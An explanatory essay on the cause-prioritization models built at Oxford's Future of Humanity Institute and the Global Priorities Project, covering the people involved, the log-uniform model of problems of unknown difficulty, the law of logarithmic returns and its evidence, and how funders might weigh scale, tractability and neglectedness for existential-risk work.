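# Formal models of cause prioritization and of the timing of existential-risk work at the Future of Humanity Institute

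## The decision the models address and the people who built them

Cause prioritization is the study of which problems most deserve extra money and labour. Between 2014 and 2016 a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, applied it to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt did most of the work. Their models are short formulas with a handful of inputs, many of them guesses. They estimate roughly how much more good an extra hour or dollar does in one place than in another.

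### A funder with a fixed sum

A foundation with $10 million to spend on reducing existential risk could pay for research on making advanced AI safe, or for defences against engineered pandemics. If it picks AI, it could hire researchers now or train students who will start work in ten years. It could also spend the whole sum this year, or invest most of it and spend later. The foundation will probably never find out whether it chose well, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is little evidence of who prevented it.

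So it has to go by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 5 million lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 5,000 lives.

The foundation, though, needs to know the marginal value of AI safety research, which is the expected good that one more unit of money or labour does, given what others will spend anyway. The expected value of the research as a whole is of little use to it, because its grants add to money that governments, companies and other donors will spend on the same risks whatever it does. A grant to hire a researcher whom a laboratory was about to hire regardless has a marginal value close to zero.

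Work in a field usually has diminishing returns as the field grows. The first safety engineer at a chemical plant fixes the obvious hazards, leaving the twentieth to look for rare ones. Cotton-Barratt (2015) relies on this pattern throughout *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, arguing that an extra year of work on a problem tends to achieve less when the total amount of work is larger.

For example, suppose the world has spent $100 million on risk A, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and $2 million on risk B, lowering it by 0.01 points. Per million dollars, the spending on A has achieved twice as much. But suppose the next million would lower the chance by only 0.001 points if spent on A, and by 0.004 points if spent on B. Then the foundation would do four times as much good by giving it to B. It should keep funding B until the next million there does no better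 than the next million on A. A small donor may never reach that point, but a large one probably will, and will then fund work on both risks.

How fast returns diminish therefore matters a great deal. For problems of unknown difficulty, FHI modeled returns with a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of total resources brings the same expected gain.

Decisions about AI risk also depend on timelines, which are beliefs about when AI of a given level will arrive, stated as probabilities over dates. Someone might put a 10% chance on human-level AI within 20 years and a 50% chance on it within 50. In *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded some of this research, Kumar (2016) gives an example of how timelines could affect what researchers work on. If AI as generally capable as a person were five years away, they might stick to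 the most essential safety work, such as making AI systems more transparent. With thirty years, they could do more theory.

A funder can take timelines into account without trying to change them. In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a set of talk slides, Cotton-Barratt (2017) described a good target for influence as something that people can shift significantly, in a direction they know is better, and that has a large effect on the probability of a good outcome. He gave the amount of well-directed safety work as an example of a good target and timelines as an example of a bad one. Timelines still affect which work to fund, because a funder who expected AI in 5 years would want different work from one who expected it in 50.

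### Why the models compare one risk-reduction project with another

The foundation might have started with a broader and much harder question, such as whether to give to AI safety or to malaria nets. To answer it, somebody has to decide how many children's lives today are worth as much as a 0.001-point fall in the chance of extinction. That depends on how many people might live in the future, how well they would live, and whether their interests count as much as those of people alive now. Cotton-Barratt also points out that ordinary goods may themselves affect existential risk. A richer world might be better at handling dangerous technology, or might build it sooner.

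He avoids all this by comparing only different kinds of existential-risk work, so that the benefits on both sides share a unit. Let *V* be the value of avoiding an existential catastrophe, in any unit. Suppose a million dollars lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* if it goes to pandemic defence and by *b* if it goes to AI safety. The two grants are worth *a* × *V* and *b* × *V*, so their ratio is *a* / *b*, which doesn't depend on *V*. Two people can therefore rank the grants the same way even if one thinks the future holds ten billion people and the other thinks it holds ten trillion.

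This is a good trick, but it works less cleanly across different risks than the algebra implies, partly because the risks interact. Suppose AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and pandemics carry an independent 1% chance. Humanity survives both with probability 0.90 × 0.99. Taking 0.1 percentage points off the AI risk raises that probability by 0.001 × 0.99. Taking the same amount off the pandemic risk raises it by only 0.001 × 0.90, because in some of the worlds that escape the pandemic, AI destroys the future anyway. The AI reduction is therefore worth 10% more. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, and Cotton-Barratt's full model accounts for part of it, because it uses the absolute probability of facing a risk, which already allows for the chance that humanity never gets that far.

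Side benefits are harder to handle. Pandemic defences also save lives in ordinary outbreaks, while a theoretical paper on AI safety has few comparable benefits. A funder who wants to count those lives needs a figure for *V*, as does one who has yet to decide whether to support risk reduction at all. Leaving out *V* is safest in comparisons within a single risk. Cotton-Barratt's most detailed comparison is of this kind, between AI safety work aimed at early arrival and work aimed at late arrival.

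Even there he asks for caution, calling his models crude and hesitating to take their output at face value. They estimate the broad value of working on an area, so a funder comparing two specific proposals must still judge how much leverage each one offers.

### FHI and the Global Priorities Project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. It was initially set up for three years but lasted nineteen. In its closing statement, FHI described itself as a multidisciplinary group that drew on philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics and tried to shield its members from ordinary academic pressures.

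In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report, Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, recalls that its members discussed how to choose research topics from early on. They concluded that they should leave many worthy topics to other people, or to the future, and work where their own marginal benefit was greatest. The models of 2014 to 2016 quantified this way of thinking, which the institute already had long before. By then AI had also become one of its main subjects. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

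FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This is FHI's side, as told by Sandberg, who warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

Much of the modelling came out of the Global Priorities Project, a smaller body that started in January 2014. Bowerman (2014), in *Special Projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, described it as a joint research initiative of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is an Oxford organisation that promotes effective altruism, a research field and community that looks for the best ways to do good and tries to put them into practice.

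In March 2014 Cotton-Barratt, the project's lead researcher, put its staff at around one and a half full-time people, some of them on FHI's payroll, according to Grace's *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. The project used about 34 months of full-time work in its first two years, including policy work for the British government, and Cotton-Barratt did nearly half of the total. Readers should probably judge the models as the work of a very small team that was also doing other things.

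Its audiences were policy makers and philanthropists. Its researchers had wanted a principled way to compare work on catastrophic risks with work in other areas. They never found one that satisfied them, but the attempt produced methods for comparing one kind of risk work with another, which helped them win a grant for prioritisation within AI safety.

Cotton-Barratt had doubts about quantitative models from the start. He told Grace that modellers can leave out a factor without noticing, give too much weight to the factors they include, and seem more confident than they are. For long-run effects, he thought the best quantitative models of the time might be worse than qualitative arguments. He still favoured quantification, partly because an explicit model gives people something definite to disagree about. He also did not much like the name of the field, because "cause" makes people think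 of causation.

The project was briefly a separate team before the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) merged it with its other teams that July (CEA, 2016). In 2017, CEA's policy work moved to FHI (CEA, *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans*). The similarly named Global Priorities Institute was a separate academic body. CEA incubated it in 2016 and 2017, and it then became part of Oxford University.

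### The authors

Toby Ord is a philosopher who was a research fellow at FHI and earned his BPhil and DPhil at Oxford between 2003 and 2009, according to the University of Oxford. Before he turned to existential risk, he worked on the ethics of global health and poverty, which led him to found Giving What We Can, a society whose members donate to highly effective charities, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*. He argued, in part, that aid could achieve far more if donors chose their priorities better. His models of existential-risk work apply the same concern to a subject with much less data.

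Owen Cotton-Barratt has a doctorate in mathematics, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt*. He had also worked on health economics and social choice, the theory of how groups combine their members' preferences. His 2015 report lists FHI and the Global Priorities Project as his affiliations, and by 2016 he was director of research at CEA and still had a post at FHI.

Seb Farquhar has a master's degree in physics and philosophy and was previously a management consultant at McKinsey. He joined CEA to establish the Global Priorities Project and later became a project manager at FHI, according to a short profile titled *Seb Farquhar*. In 2016 he published an analysis of spending on AI safety. Kumar reports Farquhar's finding that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept pace with the field's growth.

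Max Dalton is the economist of the group. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a master's in economics at York before joining the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as a researcher, according to CEA's *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* (2019). He had spent the summer of 2014 as an intern at the Global Priorities Project. By 2016 he had built a mathematical model of how extra money and people produce progress on a safety problem. The Org's staff profile *Max Dalton* includes FHI among the places where he did research, but his post was at CEA, so calling his work an FHI model is a little loose.

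Few of the people who built the models were economists, even though marginal value and diminishing returns are standard economics. In his conversation with Grace, Cotton-Barratt said that economists regard themselves, with fair justification, as the experts on how to set priorities. But he complained that they seldom go on to rank causes, and he wanted more of them to work in the area. The nearest thing he saw to an economists' ranking came from the Copenhagen Consensus Centre, a think tank that asks economists to compare ways of spending on global problems. He admired it, but thought its cost-benefit analysis could miss important indirect effects and was weak on speculative work. Research on reducing existential risk is among the most speculative work in philanthropy, so the FHI group had reason to build its own models. With few economists, though, the group was less likely to notice when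 an economist had already solved part of the problem.

### The decisions in order

A funder who has decided to think in terms of marginal value meets these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much does extra work achieve when nobody knows how hard the problem is?
2. Which cause should get the next dollar, given its scale, its tractability and its neglectedness (how much solving it is worth, how readily extra effort solves it, and how little effort it already gets)?
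3. What is a given reduction in existential risk worth, for a funder who must weigh it against other goods?
4. Which kinds of work should come first: research on the risk itself, or work that improves or enlarges later efforts?
5. How much should go to preparing for AI that arrives early, and how much for AI that arrives late?
6. What share of the fund should the funder spend each year?

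## Estimating what extra work achieves when difficulty is unknown

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first in a series of posts for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt wanted a formula, simple enough for quick estimates, for how much an extra unit of money or labour raises the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty. His examples were building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In 2014 nobody could say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work either would take. He contrasted them with giving every child a laptop, a huge job whose cost a planner can estimate fairly well because it consists of one known task repeated many times.

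The formula is for one-off problems, such as research questions and some political campaigns. Answering a research question for the first time may take decades, but answering it again takes no work, so past experience offers few close comparisons. Breaking the problem into parts is of limited help because a single sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt counts a problem's difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing the work needed.

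### A threshold and a scale-free prior

Suppose each problem has a difficulty *D*, the total resources needed to solve it. Anything less achieves nothing. This is a simplification, because researchers vary in ability and luck plays a part, but Cotton-Barratt doubted that a more realistic version would change the expected returns by much.

A funder doesn't know *D* but has a probability distribution over it. The chance that *z* units of resources solve the problem is the probability that *D* is no larger than *z*. One more unit adds a marginal chance equal to the height of the distribution at *z*, so the shape of the distribution determines how fast returns diminish.

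One approach is to assume complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a problem's difficulty has no reason to measure it in hours rather than decades, so changing the units shouldn't change the shape of their probability distribution. Only a power law has this property. Its density at difficulty *D* is proportional to 1/*D*^(*a* + 1), where *a* is a positive number that sets how quickly the curve falls.

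There's a technical snag, which is that the area under this curve near zero is infinite, while probabilities have to add up to 1. Failure removes the snag. Once the world has spent *z* without success, *D* must be larger than *z*, and the infinite part of the curve drops out. What remains is a Pareto distribution, a curve that economists often use for incomes and wealth. The probability that *D* exceeds some larger amount *t* is now (*z*/*t*)ᵃ, which gives:

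chance that the next unit succeeds = *a* / *z*

With *a* = 1 and 100 researcher-years already spent, the next researcher-year has about a 1% chance of success, and the next 100 together have a 50% chance. With *a* = 0.15, those chances fall to 0.15% and about 10%.

Cotton-Barratt took this model from Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013), which applied it to time rather than money. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person in all areas. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Mennen wanted to predict when researchers would first have a clear idea of how much work remained, not when AGI would arrive. They compared that moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway.

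One of their justifications for the Pareto curve doesn't need a threshold. Suppose success arrives at a constant but unknown rate, and that beliefs about the rate are scale-free. After a time *z* with no success, the best estimate of the rate is *a*/*z*, because a long run of failures is evidence that the rate is low. This is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely something is from how often it has happened so far. Since the same formula can be derived without a threshold, it is less worrying that real problems don't have sharp ones.

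*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the AI safety funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), later took a similar approach to AGI. It updates only on the inputs to AI research, such as time, researchers and computing power, and on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Its beta-geometric distribution treats each unit of input as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failed trials, the chance of success on the next is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*), where *a* and *b* describe the starting beliefs. This is close to the Pareto result, *a*/*n*, when *n* is large, but it stays below 1 when *n* is small, whereas *a*/*z* goes to infinity as *z* goes to zero.

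A Pareto curve is highest at the present moment, so Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed curve with the same median would suggest. This peak is also a reason to distrust the curve, because fusion researchers, for example, know that an extra $100 today won't solve fusion today. Cotton-Barratt raised this objection himself, and added that the Pareto curve implies that every problem is solvable. He also saw no way to work out *a* from first principles, though one might estimate it from a very broad class of already solved problems.

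### The log-uniform box

When most people are very uncertain how many resources a problem will take, their beliefs probably form a smooth, broad curve with a single hump on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Cotton-Barratt's alternative approximates this curve with a flat-topped box. The box runs from *x*, the smallest amount of resources that could plausibly solve the problem, to *y*, the largest amount it could plausibly need. Between *x* and *y* the distribution is log-uniform, meaning that every doubling has the same probability.

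The formulas follow from the geometry of the box. Its width on the log scale is ln *y* − ln *x*, or ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The area has to be 1, so the height is 1/ln(*y*/*x*). Spending *z* covers the part of the box from *x* to *z*:

chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Differentiating this gives the marginal chance as it looks before anyone starts work:

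marginal chance at *z* = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))

If *z* units have already failed, the funder cuts off everything to the left of *z* and scales up what is left until its area is 1 again:

chance that the next unit succeeds, after *z* without success = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

For example, a technical problem in AI safety might need anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. Here ln(*y*/*x*) is ln 1,000, or 6.91, and doubling the work covers ln 2, or 0.69, of that. Each doubling therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 adds as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, which takes 500 times as much additional work.

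| Researcher-years spent | Chance of success by then | Chance from the next researcher-year, judged at the outset | The same, after failure so far | Pareto curve with *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.14% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.014% | 0.043% | 0.020% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.0029% | 0.029% | 0.0040% |

Someone deciding today whether to work on an unsolved problem needs the figure that takes into account the failure to solve it so far. This figure starts out close to the Pareto figure, and Cotton-Barratt stresses that both contain the same key factor of 1/*z*. He preferred the box partly because people can form a view about the hardest a problem could plausibly be, while few have one about the shape parameter of a Pareto distribution.

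Near the top of the range, though, the chance of success from the next researcher-year, after failure so far, stops falling and starts to rise. The turning point is *y* divided by *e* (about 2.72), which is roughly 3,700 researcher-years in this example. By 9,000 the chance is about 0.11%, four times its lowest value. It rises only because the box rules out any difficulty above 10,000. A real research team that had failed for 9,000 researcher-years would more likely conclude that its upper limit was wrong. So the after-failure formula is safest well below *y*, where a moderate error in the limit changes the answer little.

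Even with the right limits, the box fits the smooth curve only roughly, to within about a factor of two over the central range in Cotton-Barratt's illustration. The distribution in the example above is also slightly too narrow for his 30% test, since each tenfold range holds a third of the probability. A log-uniform distribution would have to span a factor of about 2,150 to pass.

The width of the range matters as much as its location. If the problem might need anything from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, each doubling of total work adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of solving it, because a wider range spreads the same total probability over more doublings.

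A single best guess about difficulty can therefore mislead a funder badly. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years. Everyone else will supply 800, and a foundation could supply another 300. If the guess were exactly right, the foundation's contribution would be certain to make the difference between failure and success. With the box from 10 to 10,000, however, the chance that *D* lies between 800 and 1,100 is ln(1,100/800) / ln 1,000, or about 4.6%. If the best guess were instead 5,000 researcher-years, the foundation would conclude that its 300 were useless, even though the same box still gives them a 4.6% chance of being decisive. People sometimes argue that one focused push would solve a problem like AI alignment, and a 4.6% chance of being decisive may be ample reason to fund that push, though it is far from certainty.

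The box assumes that a solution exists. A funder who doubts this can multiply the estimated chance of success by the probability that the problem is solvable, but has to lower that probability as failures accumulate. Suppose it starts at 80%. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, two-thirds of the box has been ruled out and the probability has dropped to 57%. The next researcher-year then has a 0.025% chance of success, rather than the 0.043% it would have if a solution certainly existed.

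All these figures are chances of finding a solution. Somebody will probably solve most solvable research problems eventually, so extra work mainly brings the date forward, and a solution that comes a year early may be worth much less than one that would never have come otherwise. Cotton-Barratt built a separate cost-effectiveness formula on top of this model to account for this difference.

### From one problem to a whole field

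Funders more often support a field than a single problem. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argues that in an area with many different one-off problems, total benefits also tend to grow with the logarithm of total resources, over a reasonable range. He called this the law of logarithmic returns. The actual results across many problems should follow the curve, whereas work on a single problem either succeeds or fails, so the curve describes only a funder's expectations.

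The argument works only if the difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and harder problems are worth about as much, on average, as easier ones. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take about 10, ten that take about 100 and ten that take about 1,000. Solving them from easiest to hardest takes about 10 researcher-years for the first ten, 100 for the next ten, then 1,000, then 10,000. Each group brings similar benefits but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so returns are logarithmic.

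In some fields the easiest breakthroughs are also the most valuable. Returns in those fields would diminish faster than logarithmically, because later work would be both harder and less valuable.

The order in which researchers tackle problems could also matter, and it depends on what they know. Researchers who knew every problem's benefit and difficulty would start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If they knew only the difficulties, they'd start with the easiest. If they knew nothing, they might work on every problem at once, with equal resources for each. Cotton-Barratt expected real fields to fall between perfect knowledge and none, so he tested whether returns were roughly logarithmic at both extremes. He conjectured that researchers who know the benefits but not the difficulties should work on every problem at once, with resources in proportion to each one's benefit,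 but he didn't analyse that case further.

He tried some simple cases in a spreadsheet. In one, a field has 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest has difficulty 1 and each one after that is 1.05 times as hard as the last, so the hardest has difficulty 125. The post gives the total difficulty as 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem. The correct total is about 2,610, but the error doesn't affect the results.

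If researchers work on all the problems at once, they have solved 16 by the time they have spent 200 units, 58 by 1,000 units and 81 by 2,000. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return at 1,000 units should be a fifth of what it was at 200, and in the spreadsheet it was about a quarter. The gap is wider between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the marginal return should halve but fell only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems instead of 100, spaced in the same way, it fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same range.

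Returns decline too slowly in this model because each solved problem frees up resources for the ones that remain, until the whole field is working on a single problem. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this was mostly an artefact. In most fields, more work seems to raise more questions, though the classification of finite simple groups, a huge project in pure mathematics with a definite end, may be an exception.

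If researchers take the easiest problems first, the same 100-problem field follows the law more closely, and one can work out the result by hand. After *T* units of spending, the next problem has difficulty 1 + 0.05*T*, so the marginal return is 1 / (1 + 0.05*T*). At 200 units that is 1/11 and at 1,000 units it is 1/51, a fall to 22% where the law gives 20%. (Because the benefits are all equal, this is also the order that perfectly informed researchers would choose.)

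The formula also shows where the law stops working. Between 1 unit and 2, spending doubles but the marginal return falls by only about 5%, because the easiest problems are all about equally easy. Once spending reaches 2,610 units, every problem is solved and the next unit achieves nothing. Returns are close to logarithmic from perhaps 100 units to 2,610, a factor of about 26. A funder therefore has weak grounds for assuming that the law covers a young field's growth from two researchers to two thousand, a thousandfold increase. Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down towards the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety was at its beginning when he wrote.

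### What the data support

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, looked for logarithmic returns in drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research progress. His guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, says it is often reasonable, as a first approximation, to assume that returns diminish logarithmically.

Scannell reports, in a volume from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that new drug approvals in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce such a fall if total past spending had grown about a hundredfold in that time.

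But other things may have caused the decline. *Endogenous Productivity of Demand-Induced R&D*, a working paper on the drug industry over the past three decades, used outside shocks to demand to isolate the effect of extra research spending. It found that returns to scale had been very stable while overall productivity dropped significantly. It tentatively explains this with an idea from the economist David Ricardo. When demand for a crop rises, farmers bring poorer land into use, and drug companies may likewise take on less promising research projects when demand for drugs rises. This resembles a field working through its best problems first, except that demand also affects how quickly they are used up.

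Drug approvals are also a poor measure of benefit. Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose a little, but each new drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases.

Computer chips raise a more basic difficulty, because the same data can show diminishing or increasing returns depending on what counts as a unit of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each doubling counts as one unit of progress, returns diminished sharply, roughly as the law predicts. Measured in transistors per chip, however, returns increased, because forty years of doubling every two years multiplies density about a millionfold, far more than the increase in research effort.

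Experience curves have this problem too. They usually show a product's unit cost falling by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Returns are logarithmic if every 10% cut in cost is equally valuable, but they diminish faster if value is measured in dollars saved per unit, because 10% of a lower cost is less money.

Health research has a more natural unit in years of life saved. According to an OECD review of this evidence, Bloom and his co-authors found that a steady supply of research effort brought smaller and smaller improvements in several important health outcomes. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so would many other curves that flatten out. Overall, the data support diminishing returns in mature fields much better than they support the logarithm in particular. A funder can also learn little from them about fields as small as AI safety was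 in 2014.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher ran into similar trouble with a law of the same name. He published a chapter on it, *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications* (1997), well before the Oxford work began. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information. When information grows exponentially, knowledge therefore grows only linearly. A reviewer of his book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that he moved between several meanings of "knowledge" and relied on doubtful measures of importance, such as how often people cite a finding. Cotton-Barratt's law relates benefits to resources rather than knowledge to information, but it is just as sensitive to the choice of measure.

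### When returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt called his single-problem models "models-from-ignorance". A funder who knows something about how a problem works should use that knowledge instead, and doing so can greatly change the estimate.

When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent any money on a vaccine against it. On the logarithmic curve, going from $1 million to $2 million would have done as much good as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. Yet $2 million could never have paid to get doses to billions of people, while the second $100 billion might well have determined whether they got them. Early money can still do a lot of good by attracting later money, but in this case far more than $2 million was going to be spent anyway.

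The vaccine is an extreme case of a problem known to require a minimum amount of work. Suppose a project needs 1,000 units of routine work, plus an unknown extra amount between 10 and 10,000 units. Doubling the work done from 500 to 1,000 units achieves nothing, but a 9% increase from 1,010 to 1,100 units raises the chance of success from zero to a third. Returns increase at first and diminish later, giving an S-shaped curve that also matters for how fast to spend a fund.

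A known upper limit on the work required distorts the curve at the other end. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to succeed after 100,000 units of work, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker method exists. Returns may be roughly logarithmic while researchers look for a shortcut, but all the remaining probability of success is at 100,000 units, so someone who has already put in 90,000 has good reason to finish.

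The law for whole fields fails when benefits are heavy-tailed, meaning that one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Progress then comes mostly in a single jump, and adding more small problems won't smooth it out. Cotton-Barratt excluded such fields from the law and suggested using the single-problem model for them or building a hybrid. Technical AI safety might be such a field. If a single method for controlling advanced AI were worth more than everything else in the field combined, it would be more useful for a funder to know the chance of finding that method than the field's average returns.

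*Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that the amount of money funders could spend at each level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law, with many mediocre options and very few excellent ones. If funders take the best options first, the value of the next dollar falls as 1 over total spending raised to some power, η (eta). Returns are logarithmic when η is 1. Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 equally valuable problems fits this case, except at its ends.

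According to the post, Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns to its grants by default (η = 1), but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health. Doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar if η is 1, but lowers it by only 23% if η is 0.375. A tenfold increase lowers it by 90% in the first case and 58% in the second. A funder who wrongly assumes logarithmic returns in a field like GiveWell's will shift money elsewhere too early.

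In the discussion below the post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his own model for the difficulty of finding important research breakthroughs. He thought a power law might better describe opportunities to fund research, because a funder that advertises its willingness to pay will attract many mediocre projects. If other funders have already taken the best opportunities, the best of those left will be about equally good, and returns will be flatter for a while. A foundation chooses among the projects on offer, so its returns can differ from the returns to research effort.

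Another commenter pointed out that if η is 1 or more, the first dollar spent in an untouched field has infinite value. No real field works like that, which is one more reason not to trust the logarithm at very low spending.

The theory behind the law is also a little circular. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a thinker choosing among lines of inquiry whose promise varies over many orders of magnitude. Even if the insights simply add up, progress looks roughly logarithmic over a long stretch of effort, though it approaches a fixed ceiling and so is ultimately worse than logarithmic. The usual explanation for the wide variation in promise is that people pursue the easiest gains first and face diminishing returns afterwards, but the post acknowledges that this largely assumes what it is meant to explain. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that difficulties are spread evenly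 over orders of magnitude is open to the same objection, since the logarithm follows almost directly from it.

### When failure may mean a bad idea or a hard problem

In the box model, failure after *z* units means only that *D* is larger than *z*. Failure is more ambiguous for real researchers, because their problem may be hard or they may have picked an approach that was never going to work.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) builds an economic model around this ambiguity. A researcher has a fixed amount of effort to spend at each moment and can think up new approaches at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the researcher can't tell which. Work on a valid approach brings success at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy, while work on a flawed one never succeeds. The researcher wants to succeed as early as possible.

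If the researcher already knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach up to a fixed limit, then drop it for good. If the difficulty is uncertain, the researcher still works on the first approach up to a limit and then gives the second the same amount of effort. But if both fail, the researcher returns to the first and works on the two together for a while before thinking up a third. The limit rises with each new approach.

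One of Wu's numerical examples shows why returning to an abandoned approach makes sense. Each approach has a 75% chance of being valid. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. The researcher spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach without success. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this approach is valid falls to about 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 60%. After another 1.06 units on the second approach, also without success, the chance that the problem is hard reaches 69%. The chance that the first approach is valid then rises to 43%, because a hard problem would explain its failure.

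That 2-point gain is small, and the first approach is less likely than before to succeed soon, because success comes slowly on a hard problem. But a new approach has also become less attractive, and thinking one up takes work. In the example, the researcher therefore spends a short time on both old approaches, from 2.12 to about 2.25.

Wu's researcher also never stops trying new approaches as long as hard problems are possible to solve, even if a problem known to be hard wouldn't have been worth starting. After enough failure, the researcher becomes convinced that all the existing approaches are flawed. Flawed approaches fail whether the problem is easy or hard, so their failure is no evidence about difficulty, and the researcher's beliefs drift back towards the original 50%. At that point a new approach looks worth trying again. If hard problems are impossible, the researcher eventually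 stops generating new ideas.

Wu's model allows only two levels of difficulty, whereas Cotton-Barratt's box covers several orders of magnitude, so it can't replace the box for estimating returns. It is more useful for deciding how to spend money within a problem. Cotton-Barratt's *z* adds together all past effort, whether it went into one approach or twenty, but Wu's model treats those histories very differently. Ten years of failure on a single approach to AI alignment may be mostly evidence against that approach, while the same effort spread over many approaches is much stronger evidence that alignment is hard.

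The distinction also affects how a funder should support the people it pays. Wu considers an investor who backs an entrepreneur in exchange for a share of any success. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few new ones. Offering the entrepreneur a larger share for early success encourages a broader search from the start. But as failures make both more pessimistic, the investor has a reason to raise the share later instead, and in some cases the best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure. Researchers on grants seldom own a share of what they discover, so a foundation can't copy the contract. It could still pay for new approaches directly, for example by funding short trials of several ideas before renewing support for any of them.

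## Comparing causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness

A funder choosing between AI safety and fusion power needs to know how likely another dollar is to bring a solution, what the solution would be worth, and how much others already spend on finding it. By 2014, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, were using an informal checklist to compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness.

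The checklist had no rule for trading these factors off against each other, so two people could agree on every fact about two causes and still rank them differently. Suppose cause A is three times as large as cause B and gets five times as much money. B looks better unless A is more tractable, but nobody had specified what tractability measured.

### From the difficulty model to three factors

Cotton-Barratt (2014) arrived at the same three factors unintentionally in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He began with the narrower question of whether the only funder of a research problem should spend an extra dollar on it today or save it to spend a year later.

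Either way, the total research done by the end of next year is the same, so anything that happens later cancels out. Spending today buys a chance of having the solution a year early. On the log-uniform model of difficulty, that chance is *k*/*z* per dollar, where *z* is everything spent so far and *k* is roughly constant. Let *B* be the benefit of having the solution this year rather than next. Then:

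value of spending the dollar now = *kB* / *z*

Waiting earns a year's interest, *i*, on the dollar. As *z* grows, *kB*/*z* falls, and the funder should stop adding money when the two are equal:

*z* = *kB* / *i*

Cotton-Barratt tried an interest rate of 3% and a *k* of 1/15, which roughly fits someone who sees at least an even chance of a solution before total research has grown a thousandfold. The stopping point is about 2.2 times *B*, so a discovery worth $1 billion a year would justify total spending of about $2.2 billion. For someone who sees a two-thirds chance within a hundredfold increase, the formula gives a stopping point of nearly five years of benefit, though he writes "about four".

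If the benefit grows with the economy at the same rate *i*, the stopping point rises each year, and a funder who has reached it can keep pace by spending *kB* a year. With *k* at 1/15, that is about 7% of the annual benefit.

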